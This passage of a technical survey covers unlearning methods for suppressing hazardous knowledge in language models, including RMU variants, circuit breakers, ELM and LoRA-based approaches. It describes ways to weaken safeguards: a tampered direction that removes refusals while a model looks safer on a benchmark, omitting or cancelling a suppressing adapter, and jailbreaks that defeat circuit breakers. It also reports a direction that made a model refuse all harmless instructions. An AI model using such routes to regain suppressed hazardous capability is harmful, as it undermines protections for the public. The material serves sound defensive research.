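To find such a direction, they collected two sets of prompts that differed in the concept and recorded the model's activations on both. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's weights, rescaled to length 1, gave the concept direction w. Most of their experiments used a variant of RMU called representational addition, which has the forget loss

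‖h_θ − (h_0 + c·w)‖²

where each h is the average activation over the tokens of a text. The target keeps the original activation and adds a long vector in the chosen direction, whereas RMU's target discards the original. The forget sets were still the WMDP biology and cybersecurity documents, and the retain set was still Wikipedia text.

The table compares a random direction with a concept direction on tasks unrelated to either subject. The WMDP score is the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores.

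| Concept and model | What the test counts | Original | Random direction | Concept direction | WMDP with concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Zephyr-7B | Correct choices on TruthfulQA | 39.0% | 38.4% | 44.9% | 54.4% → 28.2% |
| Positive sentiment, Zephyr-7B | Negative film reviews labelled positive | 13.3% | 16.8% | 44.9% | 54.4% → 26.5% |
| Refusal, Llama-3-8B | Harmless instructions refused | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 58.7% → 31.8% |
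| Naming capitals, Zephyr-7B | Capitals given without an instruction | 24.6% | 11.2% | 69.0% | 54.4% → 27.4% |
| Japanese, Zephyr-7B | Continuations containing Japanese | 0% | 0% | 50% | 54.4% → 25.1% |
| Worked examples, Qwen2.5-7B | School maths problems solved | 10.1% | 6.8% | 47.2% | 64.4% → 41.6% |

In each case the model scored lower on the hazardous-knowledge test, and its behaviour changed in the direction the researchers had chosen. The maths result had the worst trade-off, since Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score fell from 71.8% to 58.7% and its WMDP score stayed well above chance.

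Some of the effects that Dang and colleagues call capabilities were things the models could mostly do already. In the capitals test, the prompt gave only a country's name and the word "Label". When the prompt asked for the capital, the original Zephyr-7B was right 91.5% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B solved 81.8% of the maths problems when the prompt included five worked examples. Training towards the concept direction did part of what a better prompt would have done, so it changed the models' default behaviour but may not have added new abilities. It also interfered with other tasks. Training Zephyr-7B towards a direction for putting verbs into the past tense reduced its score on capitals from 24.6% to 2.1%.

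The effect is weaker in RMU itself. RMU with the truthfulness direction raised Mistral-7B's TruthfulQA score from 28.2% to 31.2%, compared with 29.8% for RMU with a random direction. On Zephyr-7B, the score rose only from 39.0% to 39.5%. Representational addition raised each model's score by about 6 points.

### What the choice of direction reveals about RMU

These experiments support Li and colleagues' conclusion that suppression does not depend on any particular direction. Directions for truthfulness, sentiment and Japanese all brought Zephyr-7B's hazardous score close to chance, as random ones did. The direction must stay fixed during training, however. When Dang and colleagues drew a new random direction at every step, the WMDP score fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%, whereas a fixed direction lowered it to 26.5%. Random directions cancel out on average, so the activation that best fits all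 the changing targets is roughly the original one. The average cosine similarity between the original and trained activations (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions) was 0.98 with changing directions and 0.11 with a fixed one.

The choice of layer also matters, because a change made near the end of the model has few later layers to disrupt. At layer 30, near the end of Zephyr-7B, steering activations toward a random direction reduced WMDP accuracy only to 47.9%, even with c in the thousands, and steering toward the truthfulness direction no longer improved TruthfulQA scores.

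Training does more than add the same vector to the model's activations on every input. Dang and colleagues also added concept directions to the activations of models without this training at inference time. Truthfulness changed as expected, but WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. The fine-tuned weights must therefore disturb the activations much more on hazardous text than on other text.

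The separation is incomplete, however. The chosen direction also changed how the models responded to film reviews and harmless instructions, which have nothing to do with virology or hacking. Some of the disturbance evidently reaches ordinary prompts, probably in part because the retain loss protects activations on encyclopedia articles, which look quite different from a user's instructions.

A random direction can leak in the same way, with less predictable effects. Dang and colleagues prove that a random direction is unlikely to line up with any given concept. For vectors with 4,096 entries, as in Zephyr-7B, their bound gives at least a 98.8% chance that the cosine similarity is between -0.05 and 0.05. (The proof assumes that all directions are equally likely, which isn't quite true of RMU because all the entries of its u are positive.) A direction with low similarity to a concept can still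 do harm. In one run with a random direction, Mistral-7B's accuracy at classifying positive film reviews fell from 89.8% to 6.1%, and 93.2% of its answers were neither "positive" nor "negative". Its MMLU score fell only from 59.6% to 51.3%, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed how badly the model had failed at this task.

Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may only mask knowledge. Tests of RMU models show that much of the knowledge is still in the weights.

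A developer, or someone who has tampered with the training, can also weaken other safeguards through the choice of direction. In a second set of experiments, Dang and colleagues subtracted a multiple, c, of each activation's component along a concept direction. They call this ablation, but the setting they used for refusal in Llama-3-8B, c = 60, reverses the component and makes it 59 times as large instead of removing it. The model's refusal rate on harmful instructions fell from 98.1% to 1.9%. Its WMDP score also fell, from 58.7% to 38.4%, so the model would look safer on that benchmark alone.

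## How low-rank adapters are trained to suppress a capability

Full fine-tuning can use any of the losses described so far to change all of a model's weights. LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the same losses but changes the model only through small corrections to some of its weight matrices. Developers adopted it mainly to save memory, but unlearning researchers also use it to limit how much training disturbs the rest of the model.

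### The correction and its size

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. A layer multiplies an incoming activation vector x by a matrix W0 and passes on the result. With LoRA, the developer keeps W0 fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W = W0 + BA

If W0 is a d_out × d_in matrix, then B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in. The developer chooses a rank r far smaller than either dimension of W0. Training changes only A and B, which together form the adapter for W0.

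A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a common size in models with about 7 billion weights, holds 16,777,216 numbers. At r = 16, A and B each hold 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% of the original count.

The low rank also restricts what the correction can do. A reduces the activation x to 16 numbers, each a weighted sum of the entries of x, and B expands these into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The adapter therefore responds to only 16 features of the activation, and it can only add weighted sums of 16 vectors to the output. The added vector can still be long, so a low-rank correction can have a large effect.

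*LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the memory saving to keeping the original weights fixed. Full fine-tuning with a standard optimiser stores four numbers per weight (the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages), while a fixed weight needs only the first. For a model with 7 billion weights, full fine-tuning stores about 28 billion numbers, and an adapter 0.5% the size of the model reduces this to about 7.1 billion, excluding activations in both cases. Computing time per step falls much less, because each step still runs the whole model forwards and backwards to find the gradients for A and B.

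### Initialisation, scaling, layers and merging

At the start of training, the adapter should leave the model unchanged. Developers usually fill A with small random numbers and set B to zero, so that BA is zero. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each contains the other as a factor.

In practice the update is (α/r)BA, where the scaling factor α/r controls the strength of the correction and the developer chooses α. Dividing by r keeps the correction roughly the same size when the developer tries a different rank. LUNE uses α = r = 16, so its scaling factor is 1.

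The developer also decides which weight matrices receive adapters. If the loss depends on the activations at a particular layer, as in RMU, adapters in later layers cannot affect it. When the loss is computed on the model's outputs, adapters in any layer can help reduce it, and researchers have placed them in quite different parts of the model.

After training, the developer can merge the adapter into the model by adding (α/r)BA to W0 once and storing the result. The merged model has the same size and speed as the original. The developer can also keep the adapter as a separate file and apply it when the model runs. A provider could then store one set of weights, give vetted virologists the original model, and switch the adapter on for everyone else. Liu, Chen and colleagues count this reversibility as an advantage. For an open model it is a weakness, since anyone who receives the original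 weights and a separate adapter can leave the adapter out. Merging doesn't prevent this if the original weights are already public.

### Training an unlearning loss through an adapter

LoRA doesn't require a loss of its own. Let G be the gradient of any loss with respect to the full matrix W, and let s stand for α/r. By the chain rule,

gradient for B = s · G · Aᵀ

gradient for A = s · Bᵀ · G

where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. The loss enters only through G, so gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all work with adapters. Adapters even simplify losses that compare the model with a frozen copy of itself, because switching the adapter off turns the trained model back into the original.

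These formulas also show why the starting values matter. While B is zero, the gradient for A is zero too, so the first step changes only B. In plain gradient descent with step size η, that step changes W by −ηs² · G · AᵀA. The factor AᵀA keeps only the part of G that acts on the r input directions in the rows of A. If A is random, the first step is limited to random directions that may have little to do with the forget set. Later steps can turn A towards more useful directions, but several methods choose better ones before training begins.

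### Redirecting activations on harmful text

RMU pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random vector of fixed length. Zou, Phan and colleagues found in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) that this length needs extensive tuning, and they developed a loss that doesn't use it. They call the adapted model's new response to harmful text a circuit breaker, because it interrupts the computation that would lead to a harmful reply.

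For a harmful text, let h_0 be the activation with the adapter off and h_θ the activation with it on. The loss is

max(0, cos(h_θ, h_0))

where cos is the cosine similarity, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 when the two activations are at right angles. The maximum with 0 removes any incentive to push the activation further, into the opposite direction. On retain text, a second loss keeps the activations in place, much as in RMU. The weighting changes during training. At the start nearly all the weight is on redirection, and by the end the two losses have equal weight.

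A chat model that already refuses harmful requests rarely produces the activations the loss should target, so Zou and colleagues removed the user's request from the harmful examples and kept only the harmful reply. If a model was already good at refusing, they also added refusals to its retain set to preserve that behaviour. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on a single data-centre GPU.

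The evaluation measured how often each of two models complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench. The average compliance rate covers the plain requests and nine kinds of attack.

| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Complied, no attack | 57.8% → 4.9% | 12.4% → 1.2% |
| Complied, average | 76.7% → 9.8% | 38.1% → 3.8% |
| Conversation (MT-Bench) | 7.60 → 7.53 | 8.05 → 8.00 |
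| Average of general benchmarks | 65.4% → 65.4% | 68.8% → 68.3% |

A version of Mistral-7B trained against examples of one attack complied with harmful requests 31.7% of the time on average, and its conversation score was 6.00. Circuit breakers therefore suppressed harmful replies more thoroughly and lowered the conversation score much less. They worked least well against an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. The Mistral model with circuit breakers still complied with 23.3% of those requests.

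HarmBench measures harmful behaviour in general, not whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge. A model that breaks into gibberish halfway through a reply passes, even if its weights still contain that knowledge. Zou and colleagues describe their aim as removing the model's ability to produce harmful output, but these results show only suppression. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) also found that a stronger attack defeated the models every time and concluded that the original robustness claims may be overestimated.

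Circuit breakers remain a standard baseline, but other researchers have had to adjust the training. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used rank-16 adapters on every weight matrix in layers 0 to 20 and computed the loss at layers 10 and 20. It needed 500 training steps instead of 150 to redirect harmful activations while preserving other behaviour. *HARC* (2026) retrained circuit breakers on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, also at rank 16, alongside RepBend, a related adapter method. RepBend rewards every increase in the distance between old and new activations on unsafe prompts, so that part of its loss has no lower bound.

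### Imitating someone who doesn't know

Circuit breakers specify what the model's activations should stop resembling, but not how the model should reply. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) presents Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), a method that also specifies the reply. ELM aims to make the model continue a text about bioweapons as it would if a novice had written the text.

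The original model supplies this target. A language model changes its predictions when the text begins with a description of its writer. For every token in a forget text, Gandikota and colleagues obtain three sets of probabilities from the original model: one with no introduction, one after an introduction that presents the writer as a novice and one after an introduction that presents the writer as an expert. The target probability of each possible next token is proportional to

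p(token) · [p(token | novice) / p(token | expert)]^η

The exponent η is positive and sets the strength of the change. Suppose only two continuations are possible, the name of a dangerous laboratory method and a vague remark. The model gives the name a probability of 0.6 without an introduction, 0.7 after the expert introduction and 0.1 after the novice introduction. With η = 1, the value for the name is 0.6 × 0.1/0.7, or about 0.09, and the value for the vague remark is 0.4 × 0.9/0.3, or 1.2. Rescaling these values to add up to 1 lowers the name's probability from 0.6 to about 0.07.

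Training fits the adapter's predictions to these targets on the forget set and to the original model's predictions on the retain set. Both terms are prediction losses with a minimum, so training can't push either one without limit, as gradient ascent can. These two terms did not keep the text readable in smaller models, so Gandikota and colleagues added a third, which trains the model on continuations sampled from the target probabilities. Their forget sets contained 5,000 short passages on biology and 1,000 on cybersecurity. They put the adapters in early layers, where they found them most effective.

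They tested hazardous knowledge with WMDP. The two larger models in the table trained without the third term.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4% → 29.7% | 44.3% → 27.2% | 58.5% → 56.6% | 7.3 → 7.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3% → 32.2% | 46.7% → 27.2% | 63.7% → 61.6% | 7.8 → 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7% → 32.7% | 61.8% → 27.5% | 80.8% → 78.8% | 8.1 → 7.8 |
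| Llama-3-70B | 82.4% → 32.1% | 54.8% → 28.0% | 75.7% after | 7.6 → 7.2 |

On Zephyr-7B, RMU scored almost the same as ELM on hazardous knowledge in these experiments and slightly higher on MMLU, at 57.5%. ELM did better on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where RMU left the biology score at 46.2% and lowered MMLU to 56.5%. The RMU settings may not have suited the newer model, but the results suggest at least that ELM carries over between models more easily.

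Gandikota and colleagues also claim that models trained with ELM write more fluently about the suppressed subject. They measured fluency by having a separate model score the text, with lower scores for more predictable text. On Zephyr-7B the score was 10.9 for ELM and 24.8 for RMU, compared with 6.0 for the original model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, RMU had the lower score, 3.0 compared with 7.4 for ELM, but it had also suppressed much less there. Fluent text also doesn't always make sense. When asked how a difference between two virus families affects vaccine development, the ELM version of Zephyr-7B replied "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant" and then drifted into remarks about danger.

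Ablations, which change one part of a method at a time, support the choice of target. When random values replaced the novice-and-expert target, the biology score fell only to 57.9%. Without the retain term, MMLU dropped to 23.6%, about the level of guessing. An automated search for prompts that draw out a harmful reply still failed after 5,000 steps, and a simple classifier trained on the activations to pick the right WMDP answers did little better than chance at any layer. The classifier test is more informative than the prompt search because it doesn't depend on what the model writes, but a simple classifier can miss knowledge that the model stores in a more complicated form.

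Gandikota and colleagues chose adapters mainly for precision rather than efficiency. They acknowledge that performance still fell on harmless subjects close to the target, and that knowledge left undetected in the model could create a false sense of security.

### Training on contradictions

ELM computes its training target from the original model's probabilities. LUNE (LoRA-based Unlearning with Negative Examples) instead trains an adapter on replies that contradict the facts to be forgotten, and uses no retain set. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the training reply might be that the capital is Lyon, or that it is not Paris. Another language model writes these replies, and a filter discards any that hedge or repeat the true fact.

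The term "negative example" is misleading for LUNE. In NPO, a negative example is a reply that training makes less probable. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe LUNE's loss in the same way, but it is −log p of the contradiction, so minimising it makes the contradiction more probable. LUNE is therefore targeted training towards a substitute answer.

The tests, run on Mistral-7B or Llama-2-7B, covered invented family relations, well-known facts, private information and the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. None covered hazardous capabilities. Depending on the test, 88.5% to 91.8% of prompts no longer produced the target fact, but this fell to 79.4% to 83.9% when the prompts were reworded. The models kept 93.7% to 95.6% of their performance on unrelated tasks.

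An ablation by Liu, Chen and colleagues casts doubt on the success measure. Training on loosely related statements, such as that France has many important cities, still gave a success rate of 65.3% on well-known facts, compared with 88.5% for training on clear contradictions. The measure counts any reply that omits the target fact as a success, so a model can score well even if training has only diverted its answers to something else.

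Liu, Chen and colleagues claim that LUNE reduces computation and memory by about a factor of ten, and they repeat this in the conference version of *LUNE* (2026). They support the claim with a general analysis instead of measured running times. Much of the time saved in that analysis comes from assuming a smaller training set and fewer passes over it than in full fine-tuning. LUNE itself made 30 to 50 passes over 4,000 to 13,000 examples, far more training than the 150 steps of circuit breakers. The method also needs a list of the facts to contradict, which a developer doesn't have for a broad hazardous capability.

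### Choosing where the adapter starts

*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2025) found that gradient ascent with ordinary adapters gave a poor trade-off between computation and the quality of the model's text. Their method, Low-rank Knowledge Unlearning (LoKU), changes the loss and the adapter's starting values.

The new loss is the inverted hinge loss. For each token of a forget text, it is

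1 + p_target − p_next

where p_target is the probability of the token in the text and p_next is the probability of the most likely other token. The loss always lies between 0 and 2. It trains the model to replace each forgotten token with the next most likely one, whereas gradient ascent raises all the alternatives.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the target's logit is p_target · (1 − p_target + p_next), which approaches zero as p_target does. If p_target is 0.5 and p_next is 0.4, the derivative is 0.45. Once p_target has fallen to 0.01 and p_next has risen to 0.9, it is about 0.02, whereas with gradient ascent it would still be 0.99. The loss therefore has little effect on tokens that the model has already forgotten, just as NPO has little effect on whole replies that the model has already forgotten.

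Cha and colleagues choose the starting values of A and B by estimating how much each weight matters to a text. Their estimate is the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the text's log-probability with respect to that weight. They divide each weight's value for the forget set by its value for the retain set, so the weights that matter mostly for the forget set get the highest ratios. LoKU then sets A and B so that BA approximates the part of W0 made up of those weights, and training begins by altering that part.

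Cha and colleagues tested LoKU with the GPT-Neo models on memorised text from their training data, and with Phi-1.5B and Llama-2-7B on TOFU. Neither test involves hazardous knowledge. When Liu, Chen and colleagues tested LoKU with Mistral-7B on TOFU, it suppressed the target fact for 85.0% of prompts and kept 92.4% of unrelated performance.

Xiao, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*, argue that scores for single weights are a poor guide, because one weight usually serves several unrelated concepts, and that activations are easier to separate. Their method, ReGLU, looks for a correction ΔW that changes a layer's output a lot on forget text and little on retain text:

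maximise (1 − β) · average of ‖ΔW x‖² on forget text − β · average of ‖ΔW x‖² on retain text

To choose the adapter's starting values, Xiao and colleagues run a small sample of the forget and retain text through the original model and record the layer's outputs. From these they compute the r directions in which forget outputs are largest relative to retain outputs. A number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the retain text counts in this comparison. If Q is the matrix with those directions as its columns, the starting values are B = Q and A = QᵀW0. They prove that this is the best choice among corrections that keep the part of the layer's output in r directions and discard the rest.

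An adapter with these starting values would change the model before training begins, so the method subtracts BA from the frozen matrix to keep the sum equal to W0. The part of the output most characteristic of the forget set is now in the adapter, where training can alter it.

During training, ReGLU penalizes overlap between the columns of B and the 128 main directions of the retain outputs. As a result, the adapter's contribution to the layer's output lies mostly outside the main directions for ordinary text.

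Xiao and colleagues compared these approaches on Zephyr-7B, using a rank-32 adapter for each. They considered only models that kept at least 95% of their original MMLU score and tuned their own method separately for each subject.

| Loss and starting values | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.7% | 44.5% |
| Gradient difference, ordinary start | 58.0% | 37.3% |
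| Inverted hinge loss, ordinary start | 54.9% | 39.5% |
| LoKU | 60.6% | 37.0% |
| Gradient difference with ReGLU | 41.8% | 28.4% |
| Inverted hinge loss with ReGLU | 49.7% | 33.1% |

LoKU hardly reduced hazardous knowledge in biology, and adding its Fisher-based starting values to the inverted hinge loss slightly raised the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores. ReGLU did much better with either loss, but its best biology score was still 17 points above chance. With gradient difference, using only ReGLU's starting values worked better for cybersecurity, lowering the score to 25.8%, while using only its penalty worked better for biology, lowering the score to 44.6%.

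The results were different on TOFU, where Xiao and colleagues report forget quality on a logarithmic scale with 0 as the best value. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 10% of the invented authors, LoKU scored −7.5 and ReGLU with the inverted hinge loss scored −1.1, compared with −16.9 for the original model. The inverted hinge loss was therefore the better choice for forgetting invented authors but the worse one for suppressing hazardous biology, so success at forgetting memorised facts is a poor basis for choosing a method to suppress a dangerous capability.

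Preparing the adapter also takes computation, which can reduce the saving from using LoRA. On the largest TOFU forget set, Xiao and colleagues measured 23.3 GPU-hours to compute LoKU's starting values for a 7-billion-parameter model, because the method needs gradients for the forget and retain texts. ReGLU needs only forward passes over the texts, and with a fast approximate algorithm it took 0.12 GPU-hours at 7 billion parameters and 0.29 at 70 billion.

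### Keeping the update away from retained activations

ReGLU's penalty discourages the adapter from interfering with ordinary text, but training can still produce an adapter that interferes if this improves the forget loss enough to outweigh the penalty. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the restriction into the adapter itself.

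The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that the matrix turns into zero. If the activations on retain text lie in the null space of the correction ΔW, then ΔW x = 0 for all of them and the layer's output doesn't change. To approximate this, Ju and colleagues run retain texts through the original model and record the activations that enter each adapted matrix. They find the main directions of these activations and collect them as the columns of a matrix U. The correction is then

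ΔW = (α/r) · B · A · (I − UUᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. Multiplying an activation by I − UUᵀ removes its components along the protected directions, so A and B only ever receive what is left.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, retain activations point along the first axis, and a forget activation is (0.8, 0.6). The projection turns every retain activation into (0, 0), so the adapter adds nothing. It turns the forget activation into (0, 0.6), which the adapter can use to change the output. But a forget activation of (1, 0) would also become (0, 0), and training the adapter could not change the layer's response to it. The method can suppress hazardous knowledge only to the extent that the activations for that knowledge differ from those on the text the developer wants to protect.

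The protection is approximate in practice. Ju and colleagues protect at most 128 of the 4,096 directions per matrix in models of this size. They choose enough directions to cover 90% of the squared length of the retain activations along the 128 largest directions. They record only one activation per text, at the last token of the text or prompt.

Their loss has three terms. The first trains the model to give a safe reply, which another language model wrote in advance. The second applies gradient ascent to the original answer, and the third is an ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. The adapters have rank 64 and sit in the attention blocks (the parts that move information between tokens) of the last 16 layers. But Gandikota and colleagues found early layers the most effective, so the best place for an adapter evidently depends on the rest of the method.

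On Zephyr-7B, separate runs for the two subjects lowered the biology score from 63.6% to 27.3% and the cybersecurity score from 44.7% to 27.7%. MMLU fell from 57.7% to 56.5% in the biology run and to 57.5% in the cybersecurity run. Average accuracy on the MMLU subjects closest to the target fell from 64.9% to 63.9% for biology and from 55.3% to 52.3% for cybersecurity. Each run targeted only one subject, which is an easier task than in the original RMU experiments.

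The comparison with other methods is less convincing. In Ju and colleagues' experiments, RMU lowered the MMLU score to about 23%, which is below chance, and NPO lowered it to near chance. Li and colleagues measured about 57% for RMU on the same model, as did Gandikota and colleagues. Ju and colleagues probably used unsuitable settings for the baselines, so their results are weak evidence of how much better the new method is.

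In ablations on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the full method reached a utility score of 0.69. Replacing the projected adapter with an ordinary one lowered utility to 0.61, and removing the retain loss while keeping the projection lowered it to 0.00. Most of the protection of other abilities therefore came from the retain loss, and the projection added to it.

Another ablation shows that a model can learn to refuse a question while still being able to reproduce most of the answer. Without the gradient-ascent term, the model's replies matched the prescribed safe replies more closely than under the full method. But it scored 0.83 on a measure of how much of the original answer the model still predicts token by token, compared with 0.96 before unlearning and 0.00 under the full method.

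Ju and colleagues also translated the WMDP questions into three languages and wrapped them in jailbreak-style instructions. The highest scores were 26.6% in biology and 29.5% in cybersecurity. These tests vary only the prompt, so they don't show how the model would respond to further training.

The same constraint works in other parts of a model and without adapters. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) applies it to adapters in the image-processing part of models that handle both images and text. *Nullify* (2026) computes a correction to the activations directly, without training. It restricts the correction to directions that the model does not use for retained text and applies it while the model runs. Because the weights don't change, this method can protect only a model that the developer hosts.

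## What is gained and lost by changing the weights only at low rank

The adapter methods described so far also differ in their losses and training data, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of low rank. That requires training with the same loss on the same data and varying only which weights can change. The few comparisons of this kind suggest that adapters usually suppress the target less but also do less damage to the model's other capabilities. Most of them test the suppression of particular facts or texts rather than hazardous skills.

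### Memory, computation and storage

LoRA's clearest saving is in memory. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied both approaches to vision-language models, which read images as well as text. For models with 8 and 11 billion weights, full fine-tuning used four data-centre GPUs, while training rank-32 adapters used two. Four GPUs were enough to train adapters for a model with 32 billion weights.

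*Recover-to-Forget* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by the team that developed LUNE, reports a larger saving. A full update of a model with about 7 billion weights took 14,500 megabytes, and a rank-8 adapter took 1,800. These figures can't include the model itself, because 7 billion weights at two bytes each take up 14,000 megabytes. A developer who uses LoRA still has to fit the frozen model in memory, so total memory use falls by much less than a factor of eight.

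Computing time fell less, from 5.8 to 2.3 seconds per deletion in the same test. LoRA also adds settings the developer has to choose. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) searched over 48 combinations of four ranks, three scaling factors, two learning rates and two training lengths. A search that large can use up much of the time LoRA saves on each run.

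Adapters save storage when a provider keeps several versions of a model. At two bytes per weight, ten full copies of a model with 7 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. One copy with ten adapters, each 0.5% of its size, takes up 14.7 gigabytes. The provider loses this saving if it merges the adapters into the weights, because each version is then a full copy.

### How much a low-rank change can suppress

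Abitante and colleagues cite *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024), a general study of LoRA, as evidence that adapters preserve more of a model's existing abilities than full fine-tuning does. In that title, "forgets" means accidentally losing old abilities while learning a new task. In unlearning, the new task is the suppression itself, so a method that learns less should also suppress less.

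Experiments on unlearning mostly fit this expectation. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu and colleagues trained models to forget facts about 250 well-known people, places and works, using four loss functions. Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy more than LoRA did, by 3.8 to 13.2 points on those facts and by 5.3 to 9.1 points on facts the models should have kept.

*Recover-to-Forget* makes a similar comparison on WMDP. A full update stopped the model from giving the target answer in 82.3% of cases and kept 90.4% of its general performance. A rank-8 adapter trained on one wording of each question achieved 65.7% and 94.7%. With five wordings, it achieved 71.5% and 94.2%, so part of the gap came from the training data rather than the rank. Liu and colleagues used these as baselines for their own method, which uses adapter gradients to estimate a full update.

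Neither comparison holds the amount of forgetting fixed. Stopping full fine-tuning early could also reduce both forgetting and damage, so these results don't establish that LoRA offers a better trade-off. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to train with each method until both models had forgotten the same amount, then compare what else the models had lost.

The size of the forget set also matters. According to *DualOptim+* (2026), rank-8 adapters fell further behind full fine-tuning on TOFU as the share of authors to forget grew, though they did less damage to the retain set. With a small forget set, full fine-tuning can ruin a model. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) trained a vision-language model to reply "I don't know" about a small share of its data. On material the model should have kept, it scored about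 0.1 or less after full fine-tuning and at least 0.55 after LoRA. The training loss did little to preserve this material, but the restriction to low rank limited the damage.

A hazardous capability covers more varied material than a list of facts. The WMDP forget sets, for example, contain both biology papers and computer code. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALTER* that this mix causes problems for both adapters and full fine-tuning, because updates for different topics interfere in the weights they share.

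Their method splits the adapter. It has one matrix A, a matrix B_d for each group of related forget texts, and another matrix B_r for the retain set:

W = W0 + (B_r + w_1 B_1 + … + w_N B_N) A

For each token, a small trained component called a router sets the numbers w_1 to w_N according to how uncertain the model's prediction is. The router combines several B matrices where the model is uncertain and uses only one where it is confident. Chen and colleagues found that the model is often uncertain around linking words such as "however" and more confident around names and technical terms. The forget loss is the inverted hinge loss from LoKU.

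Splitting the adapter lets the model apply different corrections to different tokens, but the correction for any one token still has a rank of at most r, because every B matrix multiplies the same A. Chen and colleagues tested the method at rank 8, along with a simpler version that splits the adapter but doesn't use token uncertainty.

| Model and adapter | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
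|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before unlearning | 71.2% | 45.3% | 62.1% |
| One ordinary adapter | 28.7% | 32.1% | 39.6% |
| Split adapter | 25.7% | 28.8% | 55.3% |
| ALTER | 24.4% | 25.6% | 57.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, before unlearning | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% |
| One ordinary adapter | 34.2% | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Split adapter | 27.1% | 26.3% | 54.1% |
| ALTER | 24.4% | 24.0% | 56.4% |

Rank 8 was enough to bring both hazardous scores to within about 9 points of chance, even with one ordinary adapter, but that adapter was not selective and also lowered MMLU by more than 20 points. Splitting the adapter recovered most of that drop. An ordinary adapter can also do less damage if it is trained with a different loss function, as in ELM, which kept Llama-3-8B's MMLU score at 57.2% in the same experiments, with a biology score of 33.3%.

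On TOFU, the ordinary adapter had the opposite problem, preserving general ability but forgetting very little. How much an adapter suppresses depends heavily on the loss and the data as well as the rank. Chen and colleagues' WMDP comparison doesn't include full-weight training with their own loss, so it can't show how much restricting the updates to low rank helped or hurt.

### The claim that LoRA "unlearns more and retains more"

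Mittal (2025) makes a stronger claim for adapters in the title of a two-page paper, *LoRA Unlearns More and Retains More (Student Abstract)*. He studied how to make a model forget one of the classes it has learned to recognise. His method, PruneLoRA, first prunes the model, removing some of its weights, and then uses LoRA to adapt what remains. He reports that it outperforms other approximate unlearning methods and comes closer to the results of retraining.

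This result doesn't carry over easily to hazardous capabilities in language models, because a hazardous capability is not as clearly bounded as a labelled class. The developer knows from the labels which examples belong to a class, and can check directly whether the model still recognises them. Mittal's method also combines pruning with LoRA, so its success can't be attributed to low rank alone.

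The LUNE experiments, by the same team, are more favourable to adapters than *Recover-to-Forget*. LUNE's adapter matched or beat strong baselines overall, although full fine-tuning did better on some individual measures, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its greater capacity. They credit LUNE's results to their choice of layers, rank and training examples as well as to LoRA. On WMDP, the team's direct comparison supports only one of the two claims in Mittal's title, since the adapters retained more but unlearned less.

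### Separate and merged adapters

When an adapter is stored separately, anyone who has the base weights can run the original model without further training by not loading it. A merged file contains only the sum of the base weights and the adapter's update, so its holder can't subtract the update without knowing either the update or the original weights.

For users who can only send prompts, merging the adapter into the weights is equivalent to keeping it separate. A developer who releases open weights should merge the adapter, although this gives no protection for models such as Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, whose original weights are already public. A provider who keeps the adapter separate also keeps an unsuppressed model on its servers, where a thief could copy it. Merging the adapter and deleting the original removes that risk, but the provider can no longer offer the full model to vetted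 users.

The provider of a fine-tuning service can freeze the suppressing adapter and train a second one on the customer's examples. But the model uses the sum of the two corrections, so the customer's adapter can learn to cancel the frozen one, whether or not the customer intends it. The provider therefore has to test the combined model.

Further training can still restore the capability after merging, so merging also doesn't turn suppression into removal. In *Recover-to-Forget*, Liu and colleagues retrained the WMDP models on a small set of reworded target facts and found that adapter unlearning was easier to reverse than full-weight unlearning. The recovery score was 23.6% after full-weight unlearning, compared with 33.7% after adapter unlearning with five wordings and 41.2% with one.

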